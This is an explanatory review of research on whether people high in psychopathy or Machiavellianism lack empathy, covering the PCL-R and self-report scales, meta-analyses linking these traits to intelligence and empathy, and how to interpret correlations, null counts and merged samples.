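# Moral reasoning without empathy: the evidence from psychopathy, Machiavellianism and intelligence

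## The traits, the kinds of empathy, and what counts as moral competence

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that combines callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation of other people, impulsivity and antisocial behaviour. Machiavellianism is a related trait that combines a cynical, strategic attitude to other people with a readiness to deceive them for personal gain. Psychologists study both mainly because of the harm that people with these traits can do. Philosophers are also interested in whether these traits show that moral competence depends on empathy. If some people feel little for others and can still tell right from wrong, give reasons for their verdicts and act on them, then moral competence does not depend on empathy, at least not in everyone. Evidence that such people go wrong because they lack that feeling would strengthen the case that it does. Researchers have investigated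 the question using intelligence tests, empathy questionnaires, brain scans, moral dilemmas, games played for money and records of conduct.

Some of the disagreement in this research comes from its vocabulary. The "psychopaths" in one study may be quite different from those in another, and tests of "moral judgement" may measure different abilities.

### From Cleckley's patients to Hare's checklist

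The modern idea of psychopathy comes from Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist who worked with patients at Georgia's University Hospital and published *The Mask of Sanity* in 1941. The mask is the good first impression his patients made. They seemed confident, personable and sane, and their disorder showed only over time, in what they did. In *Psychopathic Personality*, a long review of the field, Skeem, Polaschek and colleagues (2011) sort Cleckley's 16 criteria into three groups. Some describe apparent good adjustment: charm and "good intelligence", no delusions, no nervousness and few suicides. Others concern conduct, such as unreliability, poor judgement and the lack of any life plan. The rest concern feeling and relationships, including lack of remorse, untruthfulness and an incapacity for love. Cleckley thought his patients did harm because they were shallow and feckless, and he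 did not consider them especially violent or cruel.

When research moved from hospitals to prisons, William and Joan McCord, who worked with offenders, described a colder and more aggressive psychopath. Robert Hare, a Canadian psychologist, then built a rating instrument for prisoners. He started from Cleckley's criteria but dropped the signs of good adjustment because they did not correlate with the other items. Intelligence and calm are therefore part of Cleckley's description but do not add to a prisoner's score on Hare's instrument. The popular image of the brilliant, calm psychopath comes more from Cleckley's description than from the measure used in most prison research.

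Hare's instrument is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A trained assessor interviews the person, reads the files, and scores each of 20 items 0 if it does not apply, 1 if it applies in part, or 2 if it fits reasonably well, for a total between 0 and 40. The assessment can take up to three hours. Most of the items fall under two factors, each with two facets. The table follows Skeem and colleagues' list, and the last column is simple arithmetic.

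| Factor | Facet | Items | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interpersonal | superficial charm; grandiose sense of self-worth; pathological lying; conning and manipulation | 8 |
| 1 | Affective | lack of remorse or guilt; shallow emotion; callousness and lack of empathy; failure to accept responsibility | 8 |
| 2 | Lifestyle | need for stimulation; parasitic lifestyle; lack of realistic long-term goals; impulsivity; irresponsibility | 10 |
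| 2 | Antisocial | poor behavioural controls; early behaviour problems; juvenile delinquency; revoked conditional release; varied offending | 10 |

Two further items, promiscuity and many short marriages, belong to neither factor and supply the last 4 points.

Hare's manual recommends a score of 30 as the threshold for calling someone a psychopath, but many researchers use 25, for varying reasons. *Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors Are Related to Character Maturity*, a study of young Swedish offenders, gives 30 as the international standard and 25 as a figure suggested for Europe. *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance*, on a treatment programme for sexual offences, links 25 to ratings made from files alone, which can be slightly too low for high scorers. The choice of threshold greatly affects how many people count as psychopathic. In *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence,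 and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders*, 15.2% of the 262 offenders with complete ratings (about 40 people) met the threshold of 25, but only 4.2% (about 11) met the threshold of 30.

Someone who gets full marks on every interpersonal and affective item (Factor 1) and 0 on everything else scores 16. Full marks on the two items outside the factors would raise the total only to 20, so a manipulative, remorseless person who scores 0 on every Factor 2 item cannot reach either threshold. Someone with full marks on Factor 2 and those two items has 24, and needs only one point from Factor 1 to reach 25. A group of "psychopaths" in a prison study may therefore include people who are only modestly cold and whose main trouble is impulsive and chaotic conduct.

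The thresholds do not mark a natural boundary either. Most of the statistical work that Skeem and colleagues review suggests that highly psychopathic people differ from others in degree, not in kind. Berg, Smith and colleagues (2013) agree in *Misconceptions regarding psychopathic personality*, and they also distinguish psychopathy from antisocial personality disorder, which newspapers often fail to do. Antisocial personality disorder is an official diagnosis based largely on behaviour, while psychopathy is largely a matter of personality. The two overlap, but many people who qualify for the diagnosis do not show the charm, shallow emotion and lack of remorse found in psychopathy.

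### Prisoners rated by assessors, students rating themselves

The PCL-R requires files and a long interview, so it suits few settings other than prisons. To study students and the general public, researchers use self-report questionnaires. The Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale (LSRP) has 26 items. In a typical item, paraphrased here, respondents rate how much they agree that success goes to the fittest and that they don't care about the losers. The revised Psychopathic Personality Inventory (PPI-R) has 154 items. Hare also developed a Self-Report Psychopathy Scale (SRP), which has several versions.

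Manipulative people may lie on questionnaires. Ray, Hall and colleagues (2013) checked this in *The Relation Between Self-Reported Psychopathic Traits and Distorted Response Styles* by pooling 45 studies that had used the LSRP or a version of the PPI alongside scales designed to catch distorted answers. People with higher psychopathy scores were slightly less inclined to present themselves in a good light (a correlation of −.11) and somewhat more inclined to present themselves in a bad one (.27). This is reassuring for anonymous research, but it doesn't settle how a prisoner would answer if his release depended on the result.

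More seriously, the two methods pick out different people. The PPI-R contains no items about crime, and it gives points for immunity to stress and for social influence, which are close to the signs of adjustment that Hare removed. Noba's *Psychopathy*, an introductory textbook chapter, uses the triarchic model to explain the mismatch. The model divides psychopathy into boldness (social confidence and resilience under pressure), meanness (callous exploitation, with little empathy or attachment) and disinhibition (poor control over impulses and emotions). The PCL-R gives more weight to meanness and disinhibition, while one of the two main factors of the PPI captures boldness. A student could therefore get a high PPI-R score partly by being fearless and socially assured, which has no direct bearing on whether he cares about anyone.

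The level of the scores also matters, because a "high" score in a student sample is usually high only compared with other students. Even the young violent offenders described above averaged only about 1 point out of 8 on the interpersonal facet and about 3 on the affective facet. Prison samples are also complicated because many inmates have other mental health problems, and a sizeable share of those with very high PCL-R totals are anxious and easily distressed, nearly the opposite of Cleckley's description.

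Reviews often combine all these groups. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled results on psychopathy and moral judgement from 4,376 people. The samples they list as forensic add up to 373 people, about 9% of the total. The rest were almost all students and members of the public. Marshall and colleagues found no significant difference between types of sample, but they warn that they had too few studies to detect one reliably. Such an average mostly describes ordinary people with somewhat more or less of the traits, so it is weak evidence about the rare person who scores above 30 on the PCL-R.

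### Machiavellianism, the dark triad and the D factor

The psychologists Richard Christie and Florence Geis turned Machiavellianism into a measurable trait. Their best-known questionnaire, the Mach-IV, has 20 statements. One is, in paraphrase, that you shouldn't tell people your real reasons for doing something unless it is useful to you. In *What is the emotional core of the multidimensional Machiavellian personality trait?*, Al Aïn, Carré and colleagues (2013) describe nine items on deceit, nine on a cynical view of human nature and two on lack of morality. Respondents rate each item from 1 to 7, so totals run from 20 to 140. In their sample of 107 young French adults, the average was about 72, a little below the midpoint of 80. Most people evidently agree, at least partly, with some of these attitudes.

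In theory, Machiavellian and psychopathic people differ in self-control. Impulsivity and a lack of realistic plans raise a person's PCL-R score, whereas a strictly defined Machiavellian waits, calculates and guards his reputation. Machiavellians would therefore be the better test of whether calculation can replace empathy, since an impulsive person might fail because of impulsiveness rather than a lack of empathy.

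The questionnaires do not separate the traits so neatly. Researchers commonly study psychopathy and Machiavellianism together with narcissism, a grandiose and entitled view of oneself, as the "dark triad". (A narcissism item might have people rate how much they want others to admire them.) *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature*, a meta-analysis of this research, found substantial correlations among the three traits and questioned whether they are distinct enough to deserve separate names. Some personality psychologists go further and propose a common core called the D factor, a general tendency to pursue one's own benefit at other people's expense, along with beliefs that justify doing so. A high scorer would agree, for example, that one's own pleasure is all that counts.

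The overlap between Machiavellianism and psychopathy limits what a study can show. If Machiavellianism scores correlate with selfish play in a money game, the cause may be strategic thinking or the callousness that both traits share. Only studies that measure both traits and separate them statistically can begin to distinguish these explanations, and their results still depend on how well each questionnaire measures its own trait.

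### Four responses to another person's distress

"Empathy" is at least as ambiguous. Suppose a man on a train sees a stranger read a message on her phone and begin to cry. He works out that she has had bad news, which is cognitive empathy, knowing what another person feels or thinks. His throat tightens and he feels some of her sadness, which is affective empathy, feeling something in response to another person's feeling. He may want things to go better for her and wonder whether to offer help, which is concern for others. Or he may find the scene hard to bear and move to another carriage because he feels personal distress, an unpleasant state of his own that he wants to end.

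A person can have one of these responses without the others. A con artist on the same train might read the woman's state accurately and see a chance to cheat her. A doctor may act from steady concern without sharing each patient's pain. Someone flooded with personal distress may be highly sensitive to suffering but unable to help the person who is suffering. Al Aïn and colleagues mainly distinguish recognising other people's emotions from sharing them, and most questionnaires in this field give scores for one or both.

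Distinguishing cognitive empathy, affective empathy and concern matters because the standard description of psychopathy combines skilled manipulation with a lack of empathy. These fit together only if the manipulator has cognitive empathy but lacks affective empathy or concern. The distinction also matters for the philosophical question, because people with little affective empathy may still have concern for others, and morality may depend on concern rather than affective empathy.

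### Four parts of moral competence

Moral competence, too, covers several abilities. Moral judgement is reaching a verdict that an act is right, wrong or permissible. Moral reasoning is giving or ranking the reasons for a verdict. Moral motivation is being moved by one's own verdict to act on it, and actually doing so is a further step.

A bookkeeper who manages a small pension fund for retired factory workers might steal from it while knowing that this is wrong. If asked why it is wrong, she would explain that the pensioners trusted her and are too old to earn the money back. She can judge and reason about morality, but her judgment doesn't motivate her, and she steals when she expects no audit. In a year with an audit, she leaves the fund alone because she is afraid of being caught, and an observer who saw only that year would credit her with moral conduct. Good behaviour is therefore poor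 evidence of moral motivation unless the researcher knows what other reasons the person had to behave well. Nor does a correct moral judgment reliably indicate good behaviour or moral motivation.

The usual laboratory tasks measure only the first two abilities. In a sacrificial dilemma, participants decide whether to harm one person to save several, and the researcher records their choice. Other tests, in the tradition of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, assess participants' reasons. Marshall and colleagues give the example of a man who could save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. Participants can score highly whether they favour or oppose the theft, provided they give most weight to general principles, such as the value of life or the importance of law, and little to self-interest. Neither kind of task shows how participants would act if they faced the situation in real life.

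This gap allows for a popular interpretation of the evidence, that psychopathic people understand moral principles but do not care about them. Skeem and colleagues make a related point more cautiously, writing that psychopathic offenders almost always know that what they did was legally wrong but seem unable to appreciate its moral gravity. Philosophers have long disputed whether someone who calls an act wrong, but is wholly unmoved by that verdict, is making a moral judgement or only reporting what other people call wrong.

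### How to read a correlation

Much of the evidence consists of correlations. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1. At −1 or 1, a straight line predicts a person's score on one measure exactly from their score on the other, while at 0 it doesn't help predict it at all. The square of r is the share of variance (roughly, the differences between people) that the two measures have in common. The two factors of the PCL-R correlate at about .5, so they share about a quarter of their variance.

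Marshall and colleagues' meta-analysis of moral judgement found a correlation of .16 between psychopathy and willingness to sacrifice one person to save several in imagined dilemmas. Psychopathy therefore accounts for under 3% of the variance in these answers (.16 squared is .0256). If both sets of scores follow bell curves, about 55 of every 100 people in the upper half on psychopathy would also be in the upper half on willingness to sacrifice, compared with 50 if there were no link. This difference can matter for theory, but it is too small to predict what any one person will say.

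By convention, a result is statistically significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than one time in twenty when there is no real link. Significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the correlation, so a trivial correlation can be significant in a study of thousands, while a substantial one may not be in a study of thirty. For moral reasoning, the pooled correlation was .10. The abstract of the meta-analysis calls it significant, but the detailed results give a probability of .11, which makes it a null result by the usual standard. A null result does not rule out an effect. The difference between .16 and .10 was also well within the range of chance, so it does not show that psychopathy affects moral choices but not moral reasoning.

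The average also hides wide differences between samples, whose correlations ranged from −.41 among 90 offenders to .67 among 24 men from the community. With only 24 people, chance will often produce correlations of .2 or .3 in either direction, so single small studies deserve little weight. But an estimated 85% of the variation reflected real differences between studies, perhaps in the tasks, the psychopathy scales or the people.

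Crude measurement, by contrast, makes real links look smaller. Psychologists often report Cronbach's alpha, an index of how closely the items on a scale are related, with a maximum of 1. In the French sample of Al Aïn and colleagues, alpha was .69 for the whole Mach-IV and only .41 for the items on cynicism. A weak correlation with such a subscale may reflect a weak link or just a noisy subscale.

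### Findings that are partly true by definition

A last problem is that a psychopathy score can already include a judgement about empathy. One PCL-R item is "callousness/lack of empathy", so a finding that prisoners with high totals strike clinicians as lacking empathy is partly circular. Independent tests of empathy are needed, and their results may not agree with the rating. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises a 2025 review that found little sign of an empathy deficit on such tests, and notes that clinicians find lack of remorse and empathy hard to score reliably.

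Past offending raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Juvenile delinquency, revoked release and varied offending are all PCL-R items, and assessors draw on criminal acts when they score several others. A correlation between the total score and a person's criminal record is thus to some extent a correlation of the record with itself. Cooke, Michie and Skeem (2007), in *Understanding the structure of the Psychopathy Checklist*, object that the instrument confounds personality disorder with criminal behaviour. They argue that the offences are a consequence of the traits rather than part of them. Hare and Craig Neumann reply that traits and conduct shape each other as a person grows up; early crime, for instance, may harden someone. They may well be right about development, but the scores would still partly measure the criminal record they are correlated with.

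Predicting future offences is a fairer test, since the assessor cannot have counted them in the score. Skeem and colleagues report that even then, most of the predictive power comes from Factor 2, and the interpersonal and affective traits (Factor 1) add little. A study that gives only PCL-R totals therefore cannot show that coldness leads to crime. It would have to report Factor 1 separately and control for the person's previous record.

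Trait questionnaires also overlap in content, both with each other and with measures of morality. The Mach-IV includes items on lack of morality, and one subscale of the PPI-R is called "Machiavellian egocentricity", so some of the overlap between Machiavellianism and psychopathy comes from how psychologists wrote the scales. A student who agrees on the LSRP that he isn't concerned about losers has already reported a moral attitude, so if he later gives little weight to harm on a morality questionnaire, he is partly repeating his earlier answer.

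## Intelligence test scores and the dark traits

Intelligence tests have no such overlap with psychopathy scales. People solve puzzles or define words, and their answers don't concern how they treat others, so any link with psychopathy would not be true by definition. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the scores have in common general intelligence. They usually report it as an IQ, scaled so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Some researchers use long batteries such as the Wechsler scales, which combine verbal and non-verbal tasks. Others use a single test such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people pick the piece that completes a pattern.

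### Evil genius or compensation

O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, set out two rival hypotheses. The "evil genius" hypothesis predicts a positive correlation between intelligence and the dark traits, perhaps because a clever person can cheat a colleague, smooth things over afterwards and so face fewer consequences. The "compensatory" hypothesis predicts a negative correlation, because people who can't get ahead through ability turn to manipulation instead.

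The phrase "Machiavellian intelligence" can make the evil genius idea sound better supported than it is. In evolutionary psychology, it refers to the hypothesis that primates evolved high intelligence partly to cope with group life, including alliances and deception. This claim about species could be true even if the most and least manipulative humans had the same average IQ. Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, notes that the idea has nevertheless been used in arguments about people who score high on Machiavellianism. Michels also points out that attempting complicated schemes is different from being good at them. The Mach-IV measures attitudes, and Michels sees no convincing evidence that high scorers plan carefully.

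### What the pooled studies show

O'Boyle and colleagues pooled 48 samples with 10,313 participants, nearly all from the United States or Canada. The average correlations between intelligence and the three dark traits ranged from −.05 to .03, and none was significant, which gave little support to either hypothesis. Machiavellianism had a slight positive correlation with intelligence among students (.08) and a slight negative one among other adults (−.04), but this contrast is based on few studies. A bigger limitation is that they left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, because they took the dark triad to describe people outside clinics. Their result is therefore weak evidence about people with high PCL-R scores.

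*Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) included both groups. Across 105 correlations, people with more psychopathic traits had slightly lower IQs (−.07). The table gives the preprint's figures for each part of psychopathy, and asterisks mark significant results.

| Psychopathy score | Full IQ | Verbal | Non-verbal |
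|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −.07* | −.12* | −.05* |
| Factor 1 | .01 | −.04 | −.03 |
| Interpersonal facet | .14* | −.03 | .05 |
| Affective facet | −.16* | −.18* | −.12* |
| Factor 2 | −.09* | −.16* | −.08* |
| Lifestyle facet | −.05 | −.19* | −.17* |
| Antisocial facet | −.12 | −.18* | −.20* |

The correlation of .14 between the interpersonal facet and full IQ is the best evidence for the evil genius in this literature, but it is shaky. Full IQ combines verbal and non-verbal ability, yet the facet correlates with neither, probably because each figure comes from different studies. Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits*, note that the facet results rest on only 6 to 12 correlations each. Michels found no relation between the interpersonal facet and intelligence. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found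 a similar positive correlation (.15) for boldness, but bold people are not necessarily callous.

Kavish and colleagues also used a long-running study of boys from a working-class area of London, who took two short intelligence tests at age 8. Forty years later, interviewers rated 292 of them on a screening version of Hare's checklist. Boys with lower test scores tended to have slightly higher ratings as men on the affective and antisocial facets. The standardised coefficients, which can be read roughly like correlations, ran from −.17 to −.27, and the boys' fathers' occupations did not explain them. The interpersonal facet again showed no link to test scores. Few of the men had high ratings, so the study mostly concerns mild differences between ordinary people.

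These details count against the compensatory hypothesis, even though some of the correlations are negative. If less able people used manipulation to compensate, lower intelligence should go with charm, lying and conning, but those traits have no negative link to full IQ. Lower scores go instead with callousness, impulsivity and antisocial conduct, which would do little to make up for low ability.

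Michels used stricter rules for including studies and reached nearly the same overall figure. The pooled correlation between psychopathy and intelligence was −.075, based on 152 correlations and 34,253 people, which accounts for about 0.6% of the variance. Someone one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) higher in psychopathy would score about one IQ point lower. Michels found the negative relation in Factor 2 and suggested that criminal behaviour, impulsivity and aggression may explain it, since all three tend to accompany lower intelligence scores.

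The correlation between Machiavellianism and intelligence was .024, based on only 15 correlations and 1,901 people, with a 95% confidence interval from −.02 to .07. A strong link is therefore unlikely in the kinds of group that researchers have studied, but nobody has shown that Machiavellians in other settings, such as politics or business, are no cleverer than their colleagues.

The most recent synthesis, *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026), reports correlations with intelligence test scores of −.06 for psychopathy and .03 for Machiavellianism. It compiles earlier meta-analyses and adds no new participants, so it does not independently confirm their results. It also reports clearer negative correlations for tests of emotional intelligence, which measure a different ability from intelligence tests.

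### Why seven weak correlations became a stronger one

Michels also obtained the original scores from seven studies, with 966 people in all. Most of the seven datasets showed a correlation of around −.1 between psychopathy and IQ, but the correlation was puzzlingly stronger, at −.32, when Michels merged them. A correlation of −.32 means that psychopathy accounts for about 10% of the variance in IQ, compared with 1% for a correlation of −.1.

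Merging can produce such a figure even if there is no link within any of the samples. Imagine two prisons with four men each:

| | Man 1 | Man 2 | Man 3 | Man 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prison A: PCL-R score | 14 | 14 | 26 | 26 |
| Prison A: IQ | 88 | 112 | 88 | 112 |
| Prison B: PCL-R score | 22 | 22 | 34 | 34 |
| Prison B: IQ | 72 | 96 | 72 | 96 |

In prison A, the men who score 26 for psychopathy have the same average IQ as the men who score 14, so the correlation is 0. The same is true in prison B. But when we combine all eight men, the correlation is −.31, because prison B has a higher average psychopathy score (28 against 20) and a lower average IQ (84 against 100). Anything that differs between the prisons could be the cause. Prison B might take more serious offenders from areas with worse schools, or its assessors might score more harshly, or it might use a harder intelligence test.

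Michels's seven sets differed in similar ways. They included serious juvenile offenders, women in prison and sexual offenders under civil commitment. To merge them, Michels had to convert some scores from a shorter checklist to the 40-point scale, and scores from two other intelligence tests to IQs. An error of a few points in a conversion would have shifted a whole sample's scores up or down.

The opposite explanation is that the stronger link is real and the separate samples hide it. This can happen through range restriction, when a sample covers only part of a trait's range. Suppose that people with PCL-R scores of 5, 15, 25 and 35 have average IQs of 104, 100, 96 and 92, and that at each level half the people are 12 points above the average and half are 12 points below. With equal numbers at each level, the correlation is −.35. Now suppose a secure unit admits only people who score 25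 or 35. Average IQ is still 4 points lower in the higher-scoring group, but this difference is small compared with the 12 points by which individuals differ from their group's average, and the correlation in the unit is only −.16.

Michels does not choose between these explanations but trusts the full meta-analysis more than seven data sets. There is another reason to doubt that range restriction explains most of the gap. If selection worked only on psychopathy scores, the standard deviation of PCL-R scores within a sample would have to be about 2.4 points to shrink a true correlation of −.32 to −.1, but it was 8 in the merged file. Offenders in one sample rarely have such similar scores, so differences between the samples probably explain much of the gap.

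Comparing slopes could help settle the matter. In the secure unit, IQ still falls by 4 points for every 10-point rise in psychopathy scores, as it does in the full population, but in each of the two invented prisons it doesn't fall at all. If IQ fell as steeply within Michels's samples as in the merged file, range restriction would be the better explanation.

O'Boyle and colleagues had suggested that a moderate level of dark traits might go with high intelligence, and very low and very high levels with low intelligence. Michels's raw scores showed no sign of an especially intelligent group in the middle. Curved lines fitted the data hardly better than a straight one, explaining about 11% of the variance in IQ instead of 10%.

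### Whether intelligence changes what the traits do

Even if intelligence is unrelated to psychopathy, it might still affect how psychopathic people feel or behave. A clever callous person might, for example, learn to hide his coldness. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* (Bate, Boduszek and colleagues, 2014) reports a search for such an effect in 50 university students. The students filled in the LSRP, took Raven's test and then viewed 20 neutral and 20 emotionally provoking pictures while electrodes on their fingers measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating.

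Neither half of the LSRP was significantly related to intelligence or to skin response. But among students with lower Raven's scores, those who were more selfish and manipulative responded less (a standardised coefficient of −.56), while those who were more impulsive and antisocial responded more (.80). Neither link was significant among students with average or higher scores. Bate and colleagues suggest that more intelligent people with psychopathic traits may regulate their responses, which could help them go unnoticed.

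These results come from only 50 students. "Lower" here means one standard deviation below the group's average, and only about eight people in a group this size would usually score that low or lower. A few unusual students could therefore have produced either result. The response measure was an average over all 40 pictures, including the neutral ones, so it did not isolate reactions to the provoking ones. Bate and colleagues had not expected the positive result for impulsive and antisocial students, and they did not measure whether anyone was regulating a response. Their explanation is a guess that a larger study could test.

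Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Psychopathy and Decision-Making*, studied risky choices by 60 male prisoners in China. In one game, the men drew cards from four decks and had to learn from experience that two of them lost points in the long run. In the other, they bet on dice with known odds. Men who scored higher on the antisocial part of the LSRP made riskier bets on the dice (a correlation of −.35 with safe play). Intelligence was not significantly related to performance in either game, and it did not significantly change the link between psychopathy and risk.

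This null result is also weak evidence. The men solved an average of only 3.6 of the 12 problems on the intelligence test, so many probably scored too close to the minimum for the test to distinguish their abilities. The paper also prints the correlations between intelligence and the three psychopathy subscales as negative in one place and positive in another, though all are small. Yao and colleagues had checked only that their sample was big enough to detect a large effect.

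A researcher would need about 1,400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation the size of Michels's −.075. Detecting that intelligence changes the effect of another trait usually takes even more. Bate and colleagues' positive result and Yao and colleagues' null result therefore don't really conflict, because neither study's estimate was precise. Whether intelligence correlates with psychopathy is also a separate question from whether it affects how psychopathic people divide money or how often they offend.

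### Callous people at every level of ability

A correlation near zero means that callous people's intelligence scores are spread out much like everyone else's. If both sets of scores follow bell curves and the correlation is −.075, about 12 in 100 people who are two standard deviations above the average in psychopathy have an IQ above 115, compared with 16 in 100 of the general population. Even if the true correlation were −.32, about 4 in 100 would. The affective facet, which comes closest to a lack of empathy, has a somewhat stronger correlation with intelligence than the total score does, but at −.16 it is still weak enough that many callous people have high IQs and many kind people have low ones.

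Researchers can therefore test how well people who are both callous and intelligent judge and reason about moral questions. If such people did badly, low intelligence could not be the explanation. In prison studies, though, researchers need to check the participants' intelligence. The average IQ in Michels's merged file was 93, so if a study found that psychopathic prisoners reasoned worse about morality than university students, lower general ability might partly explain the difference. A fairer comparison would be with other prisoners who have similar IQs but low psychopathy scores.

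## Empathy questionnaires and tests of reading emotions

Callous people are found at every level of intelligence. Studies usually classify people as callous based only on a self-report questionnaire or an assessor's rating. Researchers disagree about whether these people also do worse on separate measures of empathy, and two reviews from 2025 reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, pooled 14 studies with 5,328 participants. They found that people with more psychopathic or Machiavellian traits report clearly less affective empathy. Larsen, McLaren and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychopathic Persons Lack Empathy?*, collected 66 studies with 5,711 participants, whom assessors had rated on versions of Hare's checklist, and found little evidence that high scorers differ from other people in empathy. (This is the review that Palo Alto University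 summarises.)

### How people describe themselves

All 14 studies in Shukla and Upadhyay's review used questionnaires to measure both the traits and empathy. The participants were mostly students and members of the public, and no study involved patient groups. An empathy questionnaire asks people how far they agree with statements about themselves. Agreeing that a friend's sadness makes you sad would count towards affective empathy, while agreeing that you can usually tell when a friend is angry would count towards cognitive empathy. The table gives the pooled correlations. Each range should contain the true correlation in a new study of the same kind 95 times out of 100.

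| Trait | Affective empathy | Expected range | Cognitive empathy | Expected range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | −.35 | −.61 to −.09 | −.23 | −.64 to .18 |
| Machiavellianism | −.29 | −.39 to −.20 | −.09 | −.24 to .06 |
| Narcissism | −.13 | −.29 to .02 | .06 | −.17 to .30 |

Affective empathy shares about 12% of its variance with psychopathy and 8% with Machiavellianism, far more than intelligence shares with either trait. The results for cognitive empathy are much less consistent. Its correlations with psychopathy range from −.04 to −.57, and the strongest comes from one study of 733 people. The simple average of the other ten is about −.18.

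Burghart and Mier (2022), in *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, pooled 72 articles with 15,016 participants. Some articles measured empathy, and others measured people's awareness of their own emotions. The empathy questionnaire separated concern for others from personal distress. Psychopathy correlated −.29 with concern, −.22 with taking other people's perspective and −.14 with personal distress. If these self-descriptions are accurate, a psychopathic man on the train would be less likely to feel sorry for the crying woman, and slightly less likely to change carriages because her crying upset him. Concern is therefore unlikely, on average, to make up for psychopathic people's low affective empathy.

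Overlap between the questionnaires probably accounts for some of these correlations. *Researchers map specific empathy blind spots found in psychopathic personalities* (Petrova, 2026) reports a study by Stephanie Goodhew and Mark Edwards of the Australian National University. They gave 300 adults, aged about 20 on average, an expanded version of the LSRP and scales for affective empathy, cognitive empathy and concern. The three empathy scores together explained 58% of the variance in callousness but only 8% of the variance in antisociality. The callousness items nearly repeat the empathy items, while questions about aggression and rule-breaking overlap with them much less. Goodhew and Edwards take the 58% to mean that a lack of empathy is central to callousness, but that is nearly true by definition.

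Shukla and Upadhyay checked whether the choice of questionnaire explained why results varied, and found that it didn't. But every study relied on self-description, so this check could not show how much of the correlation comes from self-description itself. For example, a man who prides himself on being tough might understate his sympathy on one questionnaire and exaggerate his ruthlessness on the other.

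### What 1,490 null results can show

Larsen and colleagues counted significant and null results instead of pooling correlations. The 66 studies reported 1,672 effects, of which 182 (11%) were statistically significant and 1,490 (89%) were null. According to Palo Alto University's extracts from the review, they settled for a count because more than a third of the studies left out statistics that a meta-analysis needs, and researchers had failed to report over a fifth of their results. In a meta-analysis, about half the data would have been missing or guessed.

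This kind of count depends on the size of the studies as well as on the true correlation. The 66 studies averaged about 87 participants. The table shows how often a study of that size would find a significant result in either direction, for different true correlations.

| True correlation | Significant results expected |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| .08 | 11% |
| .13 | 22% |
| .20 | 46% |
| .35 | 92% |

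The observed 11% is therefore what we would expect if the true correlation were about .08 everywhere. If there were no correlation, chance would produce about 84 significant results, but there were 182. A uniform correlation of .20 would have made nearly half the results significant, so the count is very hard to reconcile with a uniform correlation of .35.

These figures assume that all the tests are the same size, independent and measuring the same true correlation, which they surely aren't. The studies reported about 25 effects each. A researcher who correlates the recognition of six emotions with the four facets of the PCL-R gets 24 results from one group of prisoners, and a theory may predict only two or three of them. If one test in seven measured a true correlation of .20 and the other six measured a true correlation of zero, about 11% of results would again be significant. Counting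 all 24 results equally could easily hide a real deficit.

Larsen and colleagues make a better argument than the raw count by comparing studies with high and low statistical power. If a real link existed, the high-powered studies should detect it more often, but 89.3% of their results were null, compared with 81.5% in the low-powered ones. Larsen and colleagues suspect that some of the significant results are false positives, many of them produced by flexible analysis (trying several analyses and emphasizing the one that works). This is good evidence against a strong, general deficit, but it doesn't distinguish a weak deficit from none.

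### Naming the emotion on a face

Many of the studies in this review tested how well people recognise emotions. In a typical trial, a participant sees a photograph of a man with raised eyebrows, wide eyes and a slightly open mouth, and chooses one of six words for his emotion: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise. The correct answer is "fear", which is easy to mistake for surprise. Someone who guessed every time would get about one in six right.

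This test measures cognitive empathy, so a normal score would not show that someone's affective empathy is normal. Larsen and colleagues' count combines results on cognitive, affective and general empathy, which is another reason not to compare it directly with Shukla and Upadhyay's figure of −.35 for affective empathy.

*Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role* (Ferreira-Nascimento, Freire and Prata, 2025) describes an influential theory of a "violence inhibition mechanism", according to which signs of distress in a victim, such as a frightened or sad face, normally make an attacker freeze. People also learn to avoid hurting others because they come to associate doing so with that distress. If psychopathic people respond weakly to distress, they should have the most trouble recognizing fear and sadness, and relatively little with emotions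 such as happiness or disgust.

The evidence does not fit this prediction well. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 2012 meta-analysis by Amy Dawel and colleagues found that people with psychopathic traits were worse at recognising emotions, mostly from faces, but that the deficit was general rather than specific to fear or sadness. A general deficit has more possible causes than a specific one. Some participants may have paid little attention or not cared about doing well, and in prison samples lower general ability might also contribute.

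Ferreira-Nascimento and colleagues reviewed 66 articles on face recognition, on either psychopathy or the hormone oxytocin, and found that results differed between the two halves of psychopathy. They also distinguish tasks that ask people to name an emotion from tasks that record their reactions to a face. In the earlier work they describe, trouble with cognitive empathy is linked more with impulsive and antisocial traits, and trouble with affective empathy more with interpersonal and affective ones. A study that uses only PCL-R totals combines the two kinds of trait and may miss both patterns.

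### Working out what someone thinks or feels

Theory of mind is the ability to work out other people's beliefs, intentions and feelings. Song and colleagues pooled 142 effects from 42 studies with 7,463 participants, leaving out tasks that only involved naming basic emotions from faces. People with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse on the theory of mind tasks, with a correlation of −.126 (95% confidence interval −.17 to −.08).

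In their meta-analysis, Song and colleagues calculated that the typical study had only about a 22% chance of detecting a correlation of this size, and that a study would need about 388 people to have an 80% chance. Most of these studies would therefore produce null results even if the link were real, so someone who only counted null results might wrongly conclude that there was no link.

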